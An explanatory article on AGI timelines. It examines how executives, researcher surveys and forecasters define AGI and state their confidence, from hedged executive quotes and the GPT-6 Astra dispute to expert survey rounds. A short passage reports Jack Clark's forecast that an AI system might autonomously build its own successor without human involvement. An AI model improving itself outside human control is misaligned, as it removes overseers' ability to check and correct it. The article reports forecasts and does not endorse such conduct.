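# Is the AI industry confident that AGI is coming? What company leaders, researcher surveys and forecasters say about timelines

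## What the claim says and how it can be tested

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical AI that would match or exceed people across most intellectual work. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports in its briefing *AGI* that several companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, have declared that they intend to build it. Commentators often add that the AI industry is confident AGI is coming. The journalist Ezra Klein gave a well-known version of this claim in the description of a podcast episode, The Ezra Klein Show's *The Government Knows AGI is Coming* (2025). He wrote that AGI "is arriving in just a couple of years", citing people who work in AI labs, researchers who follow their work, and former White House officials. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied in *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI* that Klein had spoken "with too much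 certainty".

The answer matters for investment and policy. A report in Fortune (2025) observed that predictions of imminent AGI help companies justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, and many researchers regard these predictions as marketing. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues that talk of AGI lends "a veneer of inevitability" to discussions of AI and gives governments an excuse to do nothing.

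The claim that "the industry is confident AGI is coming" doesn't specify who counts as the industry, what counts as AGI, or what kind of confidence it refers to. It can be true or false depending on how a speaker defines these terms.

### Who the industry is

"The industry" can mean a handful of chief executives or everyone their companies employ, and people often use it for all AI researchers, including academics who have never worked for a company. Klein's informants come from more than one of these groups, and the lab staff who spoke to one journalist are not a representative sample of lab staff. Executives also disagree with each other. Gizmodo reports that Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, called the hype around AGI an example of "hypnosis".

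The groups differ in what they know and in what they stand to gain. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours reviews expert forecasts. It says company leaders have the best view of the next generation of systems, but also have work to promote and funds to raise. Published researchers understand the technology and have less of that incentive, but someone who publishes good papers on one type of algorithm may not be good at predicting the whole field.

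The makeup of these groups can skew their forecasts through a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people who answer, or are asked, differ from the group they are taken to represent. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* describes how this could happen with AGI forecasts. A person's view of when AGI will arrive depends partly on knowledge of the subject and partly on temperament. People who already think AI will advance quickly are more likely to work in AI, and within the field the most optimistic are more likely to work on AGI. Their forecasts would therefore be earlier than those of equally well-informed people chosen at random, even if every one of them reasoned carefully.

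Some evidence, though old and limited, suggests that the effect is large. Katja Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, sorted public predictions made since 2000 by type of speaker. The median date predicted by AGI researchers was eighteen years earlier than that of other AI researchers, and about 85% of the AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. The two groups supplied only 13 and 16 statements. Grace also noted explanations other than selection. AGI researchers might be overoptimistic about their own projects, as people commonly are, or they might know something their colleagues don't yet know. The explanation matters because others should defer to AGI researchers if they know more, but discount their predictions if optimists were more likely to enter the field. Grace concluded that she could not distinguish these explanations from the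 shapes of the curves.

### Three things "confident" can mean

People who are confident that AGI is coming may be almost certain that it will arrive some day, think it very likely to arrive by a particular year, or trust that current methods will lead to it, mainly training large language models with ever more computing power and data.

The claim that AGI will arrive by a particular year is stronger than the claim that it will arrive eventually. Anyone who gives AGI a 90% chance of arriving by 2030 must give it at least a 90% chance of ever arriving, but someone can be confident that it will arrive eventually and still doubt that it will arrive by 2030. Klein and Marcus disagreed about timing. Marcus agreed that AGI will matter a lot "when it comes", which assumes that it will come, but he disputed that it is imminent.

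Believing that present methods will lead to AGI is different from believing that AGI is near. A researcher could think large language models are a dead end and still expect a new approach to deliver AGI within ten years. Another could think present methods will suffice but that building enough data centres will take until 2050. Journalists and executives often blur the distinction. The Fortune report describes a belief that AGI "will emerge from current machine-learning techniques" and then illustrates it with executives' remarks about how near AGI is. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI", as quoted by Time. That phrase expresses confidence in know-how and contains no date.

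These claims also differ in what would prove them wrong. A forecast for 2030 fails if 2030 ends without AGI. The prediction that AGI will arrive some day has no deadline, so no one can ever show that it was wrong, and people risk little by agreeing with it.

### Probabilities, years and the spread around them

A hypothetical forecaster, Maria, gives a 90% chance that AGI will arrive eventually and a 10% chance that it will arrive by the end of 2030. It would be fair to report either that she is confident AGI is coming or that she doubts it is coming soon, since she sees a 90% chance that it won't arrive by the end of 2030. Two newspapers could cite her on opposite sides of a debate without misquoting her, and a pollster who asked her only whether AGI is coming would count her as confident.

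The solution is to ask forecasters how likely it is that AGI will have arrived by 2030, by 2040, by 2060 and so on. The probability can only stay the same or rise with later dates, because anything that has happened by 2040 has also happened by 2060. The year in which it reaches 50% is the forecaster's 50% year, which is the date headlines usually report. Someone who gives AGI a 40% chance of ever arriving has no 50% year.

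*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of AI researchers to its date, asked each respondent for three pairs of a year and a probability, then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, through them. This curve always rises towards 100%, so it can put AGI centuries away but cannot represent a fixed chance that AGI never comes. The fitted forecasts are therefore a poor test of the claim that AGI will come some day, but a much better test of claims about when.

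A 50% year also conceals the spread of a forecast. Here are two more invented forecasters:

| | Chance by 2030 | Chance by 2040 | Chance by 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Chloe | 30% | 50% | 70% |

Ben thinks researchers face known problems that will take somewhat more than a decade to solve. Chloe thinks recent progress will either continue to AGI within a few years or run into an obstacle nobody understands. Both give AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2040, so a list of expert forecasts would show them as agreeing. But Chloe thinks AGI by 2030 is fifteen times as likely as Ben does, so they should give very different advice to a government deciding what to prepare for this decade.

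Real forecasts can be as lopsided as Chloe's. *Broad Timelines*, an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, examines one by Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the *AI 2027* scenario and a prominent proponent of early dates. Kokotajlo was forecasting AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He considers 2028 the most likely single year, but gives only a 27% chance that such AI exists by then. His probability reaches 50% in 2030. His 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest tenth and the latest tenth of the probability, runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Reporting that Kokotajlo "predicts" 2028 or 2030 would therefore suggest a precision he does not claim. Ord objects that the public hears a named year as a deadline and will treat the forecast as discredited once that year has passed.

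Forecasts with different 50% years don't necessarily contradict each other. Ord compares the curves that Kokotajlo and two other forecasters, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, drew in 2023 for when AI would be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but all three curves were so wide that they overlapped a good deal.

One more distinction changes what a date means. A conditional forecast holds only if something else is assumed. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that AGI arrives before 2100 and adds that, if it does, there is an even chance of its arriving by 2060. Her 2060 is conditional. Her plain, unconditional chance of AGI by 2060 is

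0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3,

or 30%. Her unconditional 50% year comes only when the conditional curve reaches 0.5 ÷ 0.6, about 83%, which could easily be decades later. A headline that reads "forecaster expects AGI by 2060" has dropped the "if".

The condition can also be about the state of the world. For one of their two main questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who expects a war or a ban to halt AI research must set that expectation aside, and so may give an early date while doubting that AGI will ever come.

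### What would count as AGI

A forecast of AGI means little without a definition, and forecasters use different ones. OpenAI published its definition in its 2018 charter. Grace and colleagues used two, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour (FAOL). A fourth comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of experts and practised forecasters. The panel's questions and answers appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

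| Definition | What the AI must do | Physical work | Cost limit | Must it already exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI charter | Outperform humans, with high autonomy, at most economically valuable work | Not excluded | None | Yes |
| HLMI | Do every task better than human workers, unaided | Not excluded | Cheaper than human workers | No, feasibility is enough |
| FAOL | Do every occupation better than human workers, unaided | Not excluded | Cheaper than human workers | No, feasibility is enough |
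| LEAP | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of useful non-physical tasks | Excluded | At most five times the cost of human labour | Yes, and on sale |

As worded, HLMI is the hardest definition to meet, because "every task" allows no exceptions and includes plumbing and surgery as well as tax law. An AI that surpassed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants at desk work but could not wire a house might satisfy LEAP's definition, though it would fail HLMI. OpenAI's "most" is looser still, and the charter does not specify how to weigh one kind of work against another. FAOL is nearly as strict as HLMI. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job, and Grace and colleagues observe that HLMI seems to imply FAOL or something close to it. Respondents nonetheless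 put FAOL decades later, so a definition's strictness on paper does not reliably indicate how people interpret it.

LEAP's definition is stricter in one respect, because it requires a product on the market. HLMI and FAOL concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone has deployed them. The questionnaire's instruction was "Think feasibility, not adoption". LEAP's panellists also forecast whether more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, so they are predicting their colleagues' judgement as well as the technology.

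The same label can refer to different capabilities. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* also uses the initials HLMI, but for AI that is better than humans at every cognitive task, which excludes the manual work that Grace and colleagues' definition includes. METR lists tests that measure economic effects instead, such as $100 billion in profits or 10% growth in the world economy. A narrow but lucrative product might pass the profit test when a more capable system that few people bought would not.

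Definitions also shift within one company. In his 2025 post *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and described it as a system able to tackle increasingly complex problems "at human level, in many fields". That is a lower bar than outperforming humans at most valuable work. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restates the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits humanity but doesn't define AGI.

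Some forecasters predict a year for AGI without defining it. The investor Nathan Benaich publishes the annual *State of AI Report* and grades his own predictions each year. The 2026 edition ends its list of nine predictions with "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), Jason Lee (2026) objects that the report gives no criteria for grading that prediction.

Ord still defends the term. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for entering it, even though they will find no exact step at which they do. The comparison also implies that the term becomes less useful as AGI gets closer, and Ord thinks it is already debatable whether today's systems are inside the cloud. The choice of definition can decide whether a forecast about 2027 was right, though a rough definition may be enough for one about 2060.

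### The kinds of evidence

Company leaders see new systems early, but they make their public statements under commercial pressure. Surveys of published researchers reach a far wider group and can collect whole probability curves, although the people who answer may differ from those who do not. Some surveys give randomly chosen halves of a sample different wordings of the same question, which makes it possible to measure how much the phrasing affects the dates. Polls about current methods measure confidence in those methods, but usually not expectations about timing. Forecasting panels add people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly about nearer and more ordinary events. Forecasting platforms update continually but attract people who are unusually interested in AI. Models turn measured trends into dates and are only as good as the assumption that the trends will continue. Forecasters'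 written reasons can show whether two people who disagree about the year disagree about the technology, the economy or the meaning of "AGI". Past forecasts that have come due are the only direct check on accuracy, and they concern smaller milestones than AGI.

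## What company leaders have said, and how sure they were

The best support for the claim that the industry is confident comes from company leaders. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said in 2026 that he saw "wide consensus" that AGI is coming "sooner rather than later", according to the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Axios' *Google leaders see AGI arriving around 2030* (2025) described the industry as largely regarding AGI as inevitable, with predictions of its arrival ranging from two years to ten. "Sooner rather than later" could cover that whole range, so the consensus Pichai described may be real even if the companies disagree by several years about when AGI will arrive.

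### What they predicted

Altman's claim that OpenAI knows how to build AGI comes from *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), a post on his personal blog. The claim is about AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", a phrase he doesn't explain. He attaches no deadline to the claim, and he is more cautious in his only forecast for a named year, which is that in 2025 "we may see" the first AI agents "join the workforce". Fortune (2025) reported that two weeks later, some fans had read employees' teasers as a sign that OpenAI had already reached AGI, and he told them to lower their expectations.

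His later statements are also hard to interpret. He spoke of "superintelligence" within two years at a summit in India in February 2026. NDTV presented this as a forecast of AGI by 2028, although superintelligence usually means AI far beyond human ability. In December 2026, he told an Amazon conference that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027, according to Business Standard's *AI progress 'astonishing', driving 'new renaissance'* (2026). He also called OpenAI's next class of models the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, but gave no date for AGI.

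Other leaders have given specific timeframes. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, said in 2024 that if AGI means AI "smarter than the smartest human", it would come "probably next year, within two years". That period has now passed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at Davos in January 2025 that AI would be "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" within two to three years, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, gave AI "18 months" to automate all white-collar work, according to a Fortune headline displayed beside Lichtenberg (2026), *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*. That is a headline writer's summary, and Suleyman may have qualified the claim.

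Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects AGI sooner than he did in 2025. In May 2025 he and Google's co-founder Sergey Brin both expected it around 2030. In December 2025 he said it could still be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). In May 2026 he said "around 2030, plus or minus a year" in an on-stage interview that PCMag's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) covered. In October 2026 he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine that AGI was two to three years off, adding "I'm updating nearer and nearer". His forecast may have shifted less smoothly than these dates suggest, because news outlets disagree about his earlier figures, according to Free Press Journal.

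Hassabis also sets an unusually demanding standard for AGI. He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he proposes an "Einstein test" for it. As PCMag reports it, developers would train an AI on the physics known by 1901 and see whether it could make the discoveries Einstein began publishing in 1905. Free Press Journal reports a 1911 cutoff, with general relativity as the target. Hassabis says today's systems clearly cannot do this, and hardly any physicists could either. An AI might do most office jobs well and still fail his test, so if he and another executive both give 2029 for AGI, he could be predicting more advanced AI.

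Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told Kantrowitz in April 2026 that OpenAI had "definitively answered" how far text models can go: "it is going to go to AGI" (*OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). He did not give a year. In September, when OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra, he suggested that people would look back and place the creation of AGI at about that time, and that "it might be about this model" (Hindustan Times, *GPT-6 Astra*).

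In his newsletter essay *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark saw a "likely chance (60%+)" that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement.

| Speaker | Date | Wording | What was predicted | Year | Probability stated? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk | 2024 | "probably next year, within two years" | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025–26 | No | NDTV |
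| Altman | January 2025 | "confident we know how to build AGI" | Nothing dated; AGI undefined | None | No | Altman |
| Amodei | January 2025 | "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks" | AI of that description | 2027–28 | No | Free Press Journal |
| Suleyman | By February 2026 | "18 months" (headline) | Automation of all white-collar work | 2027 | No | Lichtenberg |
| Altman | February 2026 | "superintelligence" | Superintelligence, undefined | 2028 | No | NDTV |
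| Brockman | April 2026 | "it is going to go to AGI" | Text models will lead to AGI, undefined | None | No | Kantrowitz |
| Clark | May 2026 | "likely chance (60%+)" | AI able to build its successor without people | By end of 2028 | Yes | Clark |
| Hassabis | May 2026 | "around 2030, plus or minus a year" | AI with all human cognitive abilities | 2029–31 | No | PCMag |
| Pichai | By May 2026 | "sooner rather than later" | AGI, undefined | None | No | NDTV |
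| Brockman | September 2026 | "it might be about this model" | AGI is arriving now, undefined | 2026 | No | Hindustan Times |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | "I'm updating nearer and nearer" | As in May | 2028–29 | No | Tom's Guide |

Of these eight people, only Clark gave a probability. Altman, Amodei, Hassabis, Musk and Suleyman gave a date or a span of years. Pichai gave neither, and the only date Brockman gave was the present. All but Altman, Brockman and Pichai said what would count as success, if the headline about Suleyman represents him fairly.

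Verbal hedges are less precise than numbers. Musk's "probably" could mean 55% or 90%. Hassabis gave a range of "plus or minus a year" but didn't say how likely he thought it was to be right, so we can't tell how much AGI arriving in 2035 would surprise him. Two other prominent executives were no more exact. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, has said that AGI is already here, and Mark Zuckerberg wrote in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, that superintelligence was in sight.

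### How a probability became a headline

Clark's forecast was for an AI system powerful enough that it "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". He did not expect this in 2026. He thought researchers might demonstrate it within a year or two on a model well short of the best, but that doing so with the best models would be harder because they cost far more and depend on the work of many skilled people. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reported a second figure, 30% by 2027. If that means the end of 2027, his probability first passes 50% in 2028. He left up to a 40% chance that it would happen after 2028 or never.

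The Decoder gave the 60% figure near the top of its article. The cryptocurrency news site ForkLog left the probability out of its headline, *Anthropic co-founder forecasts 'self-developing AI' by 2028* (ForkLog). The headline tells readers that Clark expects this to happen, which is roughly true, but not that he thinks it could easily not happen. ForkLog's article also says such systems could reach "the market" by 2028. Clark had written about what an AI system would be able to do, and a laboratory could have one for a long time without selling it.

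Clark was not forecasting AGI either. He thinks AI cannot yet invent radical new ideas, but argues that it may not need to, because most progress in AI comes from methodical engineering, in which researchers make a system larger, see what breaks and fix it. A system that did this well enough to build its successor might still be bad at other work, such as law. Reading his forecast as a prediction of AGI by 2028 requires an assumption he did not make, that a self-improving system would soon become a general one.

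In October, a Tom's Guide headline also made Hassabis's estimate more definite than he had. He said two to three years, which extends into 2029, but the headline gave only 2028.

### How individual forecasts have moved

*How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), by FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting tools, tracks how such forecasts change. It covers fifteen forecasters, mostly individuals, who have published at least two reasonably precise forecasts. They roughly share a definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though the paper concedes that this is "a bit of a stretch" for some of them. Amodei and Hassabis are the only heads of large AI developers included. It says that most famous people in AI "don't make specific predictions", and that those who do seldom update them.

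Most of the fifteen moved their dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. During 2025 several moved them later, including Amodei, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, and the community on the forecasting platform Metaculus. Only Benjamin Todd moved his earlier that year. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again. Amodei's change in 2025 is weak evidence against the idea that executives only ever move their dates earlier, to excite investors. It is weak because the author had to judge which statements fitted the shared definition and rounded the dates to four points in time.

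Forecasters who expect next year's evidence to bring their predicted date for AGI closer should move that date closer now. Hassabis's remark that he is "updating nearer and nearer" is reasonable as a description of how his estimate has changed so far. But if he also expects it to keep moving nearer, his present estimate is later than his own beliefs imply.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Greg Brockman greeted reporters with "Welcome to the AGI era" (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He was more tentative in his longer remarks, saying it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era", according to Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*. Hindustan Times reports that he also said he believed Astra met the bar for AGI.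 The title of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, therefore has some basis, though it leaves out his hedging.

OpenAI itself made no formal claim in its launch materials to have built AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. When a podcast host asked Altman how he felt about AGI days before the launch, he replied that it was "at best" a very poorly defined term, and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". Within about a week, OpenAI's president and chief executive had given the public very different ideas of whether the AGI threshold means anything.

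Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test that places an AI in a game-like environment it has never seen, without instructions, and requires it to work out the rules and the goal. People solve essentially all of the environments. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which wipes its reasoning after every move, and 99.9% in a setup that let it keep that reasoning. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models because it puts models from different companies under the same conditions, but the other setup is arguably closer to how a person takes the test, since people remember what they have just tried. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, said that even 99.9% was not proof of AGI, because the test's environments are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

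OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so tests of office work bear on the claim more directly. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which measures how well a model operates a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task, down from its predecessor's 75. It scored 59.3% on a set of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of several steps. Some of these results are large advances, but a system that fails more than half of the workflow tests seems unlikely to outperform people at most work. Settling the question would require human scores on the same tests.

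Something similar had happened in January 2025, when Altman said that an OpenAI system had scored 87.5% on an earlier ARC test, where 85% was a pass. PYMNTS's *Sam Altman* reported this as a model passing the "AGI threshold". In the same conversation, Altman said of OpenAI's five levels of AI capability that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI". Twenty months later, Brockman dated the creation of AGI to about September 2026, so he evidently did not count the earlier pass.

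A month after Astra's launch, Hassabis estimated that AGI was two to three years away. He and Brockman could both see what the model did. They may disagree about its abilities, but the simplest explanation for their different views is that they use different standards for AGI. If Brockman's standard is right, AGI has already arrived.

### An investor and some dissenters

Nathan Benaich's forecast of "AGI 2027" in the *State of AI Report* belongs with these statements rather than with the surveys, because he is an investor whose firm, Air Street Capital, backs AI companies. According to Lee, the report bases the forecast on how fast AI is advancing. As evidence of that speed, Benaich cites the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which rose from about $30 billion at the start of 2026 to about $105 billion by late summer. Lee objects that rapid growth is not the same thing as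 AGI and that the report gives no argument connecting the two. He also allows that the forecast may be more of a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a serious measurement. The report describes its predictions as views to revisit later.

People in the industry also disagree openly. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, chief technology officer of the AI testing firm AiEnsured, told NDTV he was "not too optimistic" about Hassabis's shortened timeline. Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to start his own company, does not think large language models will reach human-level intelligence. He also has a commercial interest, since his company is developing an alternative to them. Both he and Karpathy still expect machines to match people some day.

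### Reasons to discount the leaders, and reasons to listen

Company leaders have a large financial interest in optimism. By spring 2026 OpenAI had raised more than $122 billion in a year and was preparing to sell shares to the public, according to DT Next's *High-wire act*. Critics have long read executives' statements with that interest in mind. Al-Sibai, in *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Has Figured Out How to Build AGI*, called Altman's January 2025 essay "a fresh pitch".

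Optimism also helps companies recruit. When Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years* (2025) asked how OpenAI had attracted strong researchers early on while paying less than its competitors, Altman answered, "The pitch was just come build AGI." He said the idea was so heretical at the time that it would "filter out 99% of the world", leaving only talented and original thinkers. The pitch would also have attracted mainly people who thought AGI was possible, and the same selection effect applies to founders.

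Company leaders have an incentive to say more about AGI than they believe. There is also a separate selection effect, because the people who become leaders already believed AGI was coming before they had anything to sell. Evidence that Altman or Amodei is sincere would address the concern about incentives but not the one about selection.

Some leaders also want influence over policy. Hassabis ended Google's developer conference in May 2026 by saying that humanity stood in the "foothills of the singularity" (the singularity is a hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence). He told Semafor that Google had "debated it back and forth" beforehand and that he wanted to be authentic about his view of AGI. In Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he acknowledged that some of his terms were "a little bit provocative" and said he had chosen them to make governments, economists and the public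 prepare more urgently. Wanting governments to hurry is a more public-spirited motive than raising money, but it also gives leaders a reason to stress the early end of the range.

Some of what company leaders have said is hard to explain as salesmanship alone. *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company urged a global pause in AI development, a strange request from a firm concerned only with sales. Clark called his own forecast "reluctant". Altman has at times played AGI down. In December 2024 he guessed that it would come sooner than most people think and that "it will matter much less", as Alex Heath reported for The Verge. A cynic can reply that warning about a powerful product also advertises its power. That may be right in some cases, but the same reasoning would make any statement count as hype, so it doesn't help distinguish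 sincere forecasts from insincere ones.

The best reason to listen to company leaders is still that they see new systems early. When Brockman said in April 2026 that OpenAI had "line of sight to much better models coming this year", outsiders could not check the claim. Astra followed five months later. 80,000 Hours judges that company leaders have been too optimistic, but still among the most accurate about recent progress. It guesses that progress will take longer than they expect, perhaps by only a few years.

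This advantage is probably large for forecasts of the next year and small for forecasts of the next ten. Developers can learn a good deal about next spring's products from a model now in training, but much less about whether some obstacle will appear in 2029, because nobody has built that year's systems yet. Even their knowledge of current models is imperfect. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at Astra's launch that "understanding exactly what they can do gets harder" as models become more capable.

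When leaders explain their dates, they mostly point to things outsiders can see. Clark wrote that his reasoning came primarily from public information, such as research papers and released products. Hassabis told Axios that his growing confidence reflected the progress of AI agents, which the public can already use. Leaders may know more than they are free to disclose, but to the extent that their stated reasons are their real ones, outsiders can judge the argument directly.

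### What the leaders' words leave out about their staff

Klein cited people who work in AI labs, and at OpenAI, at least, the chief executive's forecasts may not reflect what those people think. DT Next reports that employees often learned of Altman's plans from social media at the same time as everyone else, and that some of them kept a private chat, jokingly named "Making Sam's Tweets Reality", to discuss how to build the surprise products he had announced. If he did not consult them about products, it is unsafe to assume that his statements about AGI represent a company view.

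Staff may be more confident than their leaders, or less. A company that recruited with the words "come build AGI" probably attracted believers, at least in its early years. But a firm that also needs salespeople, lawyers and data-centre engineers will employ many people who joined for the pay or the work. A researcher who sees a model fail every day may also be more doubtful than the executive who presents it on stage. The public hears only from employees who choose to post. In January 2025, teasers from a few OpenAI staff started rumours that the company had reached AGI, but the posts did not show what their colleagues believed. Finding that out would take an anonymous poll of the whole workforce, with a fixed definition of AGI and questions about how likely it is by each year.

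## Surveys of published AI researchers: who was asked and what dates they gave

Surveys of AI researchers come closest to such a poll. Respondents get a fixed definition of advanced AI and estimate how likely it is by particular years. But the surveys recruit through papers and conferences, so they include company staff only if those staff publish or attend.

### The smaller surveys

In 1972 the British AI pioneer Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence. He asked when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level and gave them a short list of answers to choose from. Nearly all of them expected it to take at least 20 years, and they split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years (2022) and more than 50 years.

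In 2009, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 people attending a conference on AGI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance that by 2040 a machine would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. A conference on AGI mostly attracts believers in AGI, so this poll is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

Müller and Bostrom sent the same questionnaire to four groups in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, attendees of AGI conferences in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association, and the 100 most-cited authors in AI. They asked when a machine would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. The median year for a 50% chance of this was 2040 among the AGI conference attendees and 2050 among the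 most-cited authors.

The AGI attendees also had a much higher response rate, at about 65%, compared with 29% for the most-cited authors and 10% for the Greek association. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, so their answers heavily influence the combined median of 2040, which people have quoted ever since.

Subsequent surveys of the wider field produced later dates. In early 2017 Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, used Müller and Bostrom's wording to survey about 300 specialists in AI and robotics. The median year for a 50% chance was 2061 among the AI researchers and 2065 among the roboticists. Nearly 500 members of the public gave an earlier median of 2039.

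Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed 165 people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018. The median respondent gave an even chance that AI could do 90% of human tasks within 25 years and 99% of them within 50. Attendees of the one conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than the other respondents and were more certain of them, which fits the pattern in the Oxford replies.

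In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. The aggregate forecast gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060. They also re-interviewed a small group who had answered a similar survey in 2016, so any change in that group's answers couldn't come from different people replying. The group's 50% year moved from 2062 to 2076, whereas most changes since then have been toward earlier dates, but the group was too small for the shift to be statistically significant. Zhang's team had also changed the definition of advanced AI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out, so their 2060 date isn't directly comparable with the dates below.

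### Four rounds of the same survey

The 2016 survey was the first of four rounds so far of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Its staff individually email every author whose address they can find at a set of top publication venues. These were NeurIPS and ICML in 2016 and 2022, and three more conferences and a journal were added in 2023. The questions have stayed almost identical, as AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) confirms for that round, so ESPAI is the best record of how researchers' expectations have changed.

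The table gives dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task. The dates come from aggregate forecasts, which combine many respondents' probability curves into one.

| Round | When researchers answered | Invitations | Response rate | Respondents | 10% year | 50% year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | May–June 2016 | 1,634 | 21% | 352 | 2025 | 2061 |
| 2022 | June–August 2022 | About 4,300 | 17% | 738 | – | 2059 or 2060 |
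| 2023 | October 2023 | About 20,000 | 15% | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 |
| 2024 | December 2024 | 19,874 | 10% | 1,580 | – | 2042 |

AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey in September 2026. This round's figures come from an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid"). AI Impacts received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. On its website, AI Impacts describes *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* as "the largest survey of AI researchers conducted at the time", but its own 2023 round was much larger.

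Published reports give two different dates for the 2022 survey, 2059 and 2060. Grace (2022) gave an aggregate of 37 years, or 2059, in what she called a preliminary report, released on 4 August just after the last replies came in. Grace and colleagues later described the 2023 survey's date of 2047 as thirteen years earlier than the previous one, which implies 2060. A recalculation or different rounding could explain the one-year difference.

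Researchers answered the 2024 survey in December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts released the results. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report, gives the same month for the survey. So 2042 is what researchers expected before they had seen any of the models released in 2025 or 2026. Some of the gap between that date and the forecast Hassabis made in October 2026 may come from nearly two years of news, so the gap doesn't show how much published researchers and company leaders now disagree.

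### How much the dates have moved

Portfolio reports that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years to 18 between the first round and the fourth. Eight years of that 27-year fall came from the passage of time, since the wait would have shrunk that much even if researchers had kept their original forecast of 2061. The other 19 years came from researchers forecasting an earlier date.

Nearly all of that change came after 2022. The 50% year moved by two years at most between 2016 and 2022, then by twelve or thirteen years in the next fourteen months, and by another five in the fourteen months after that. Researchers had kept their forecast steady through six years of fairly rapid progress in AI, so they don't automatically move the date earlier whenever the technology improves.

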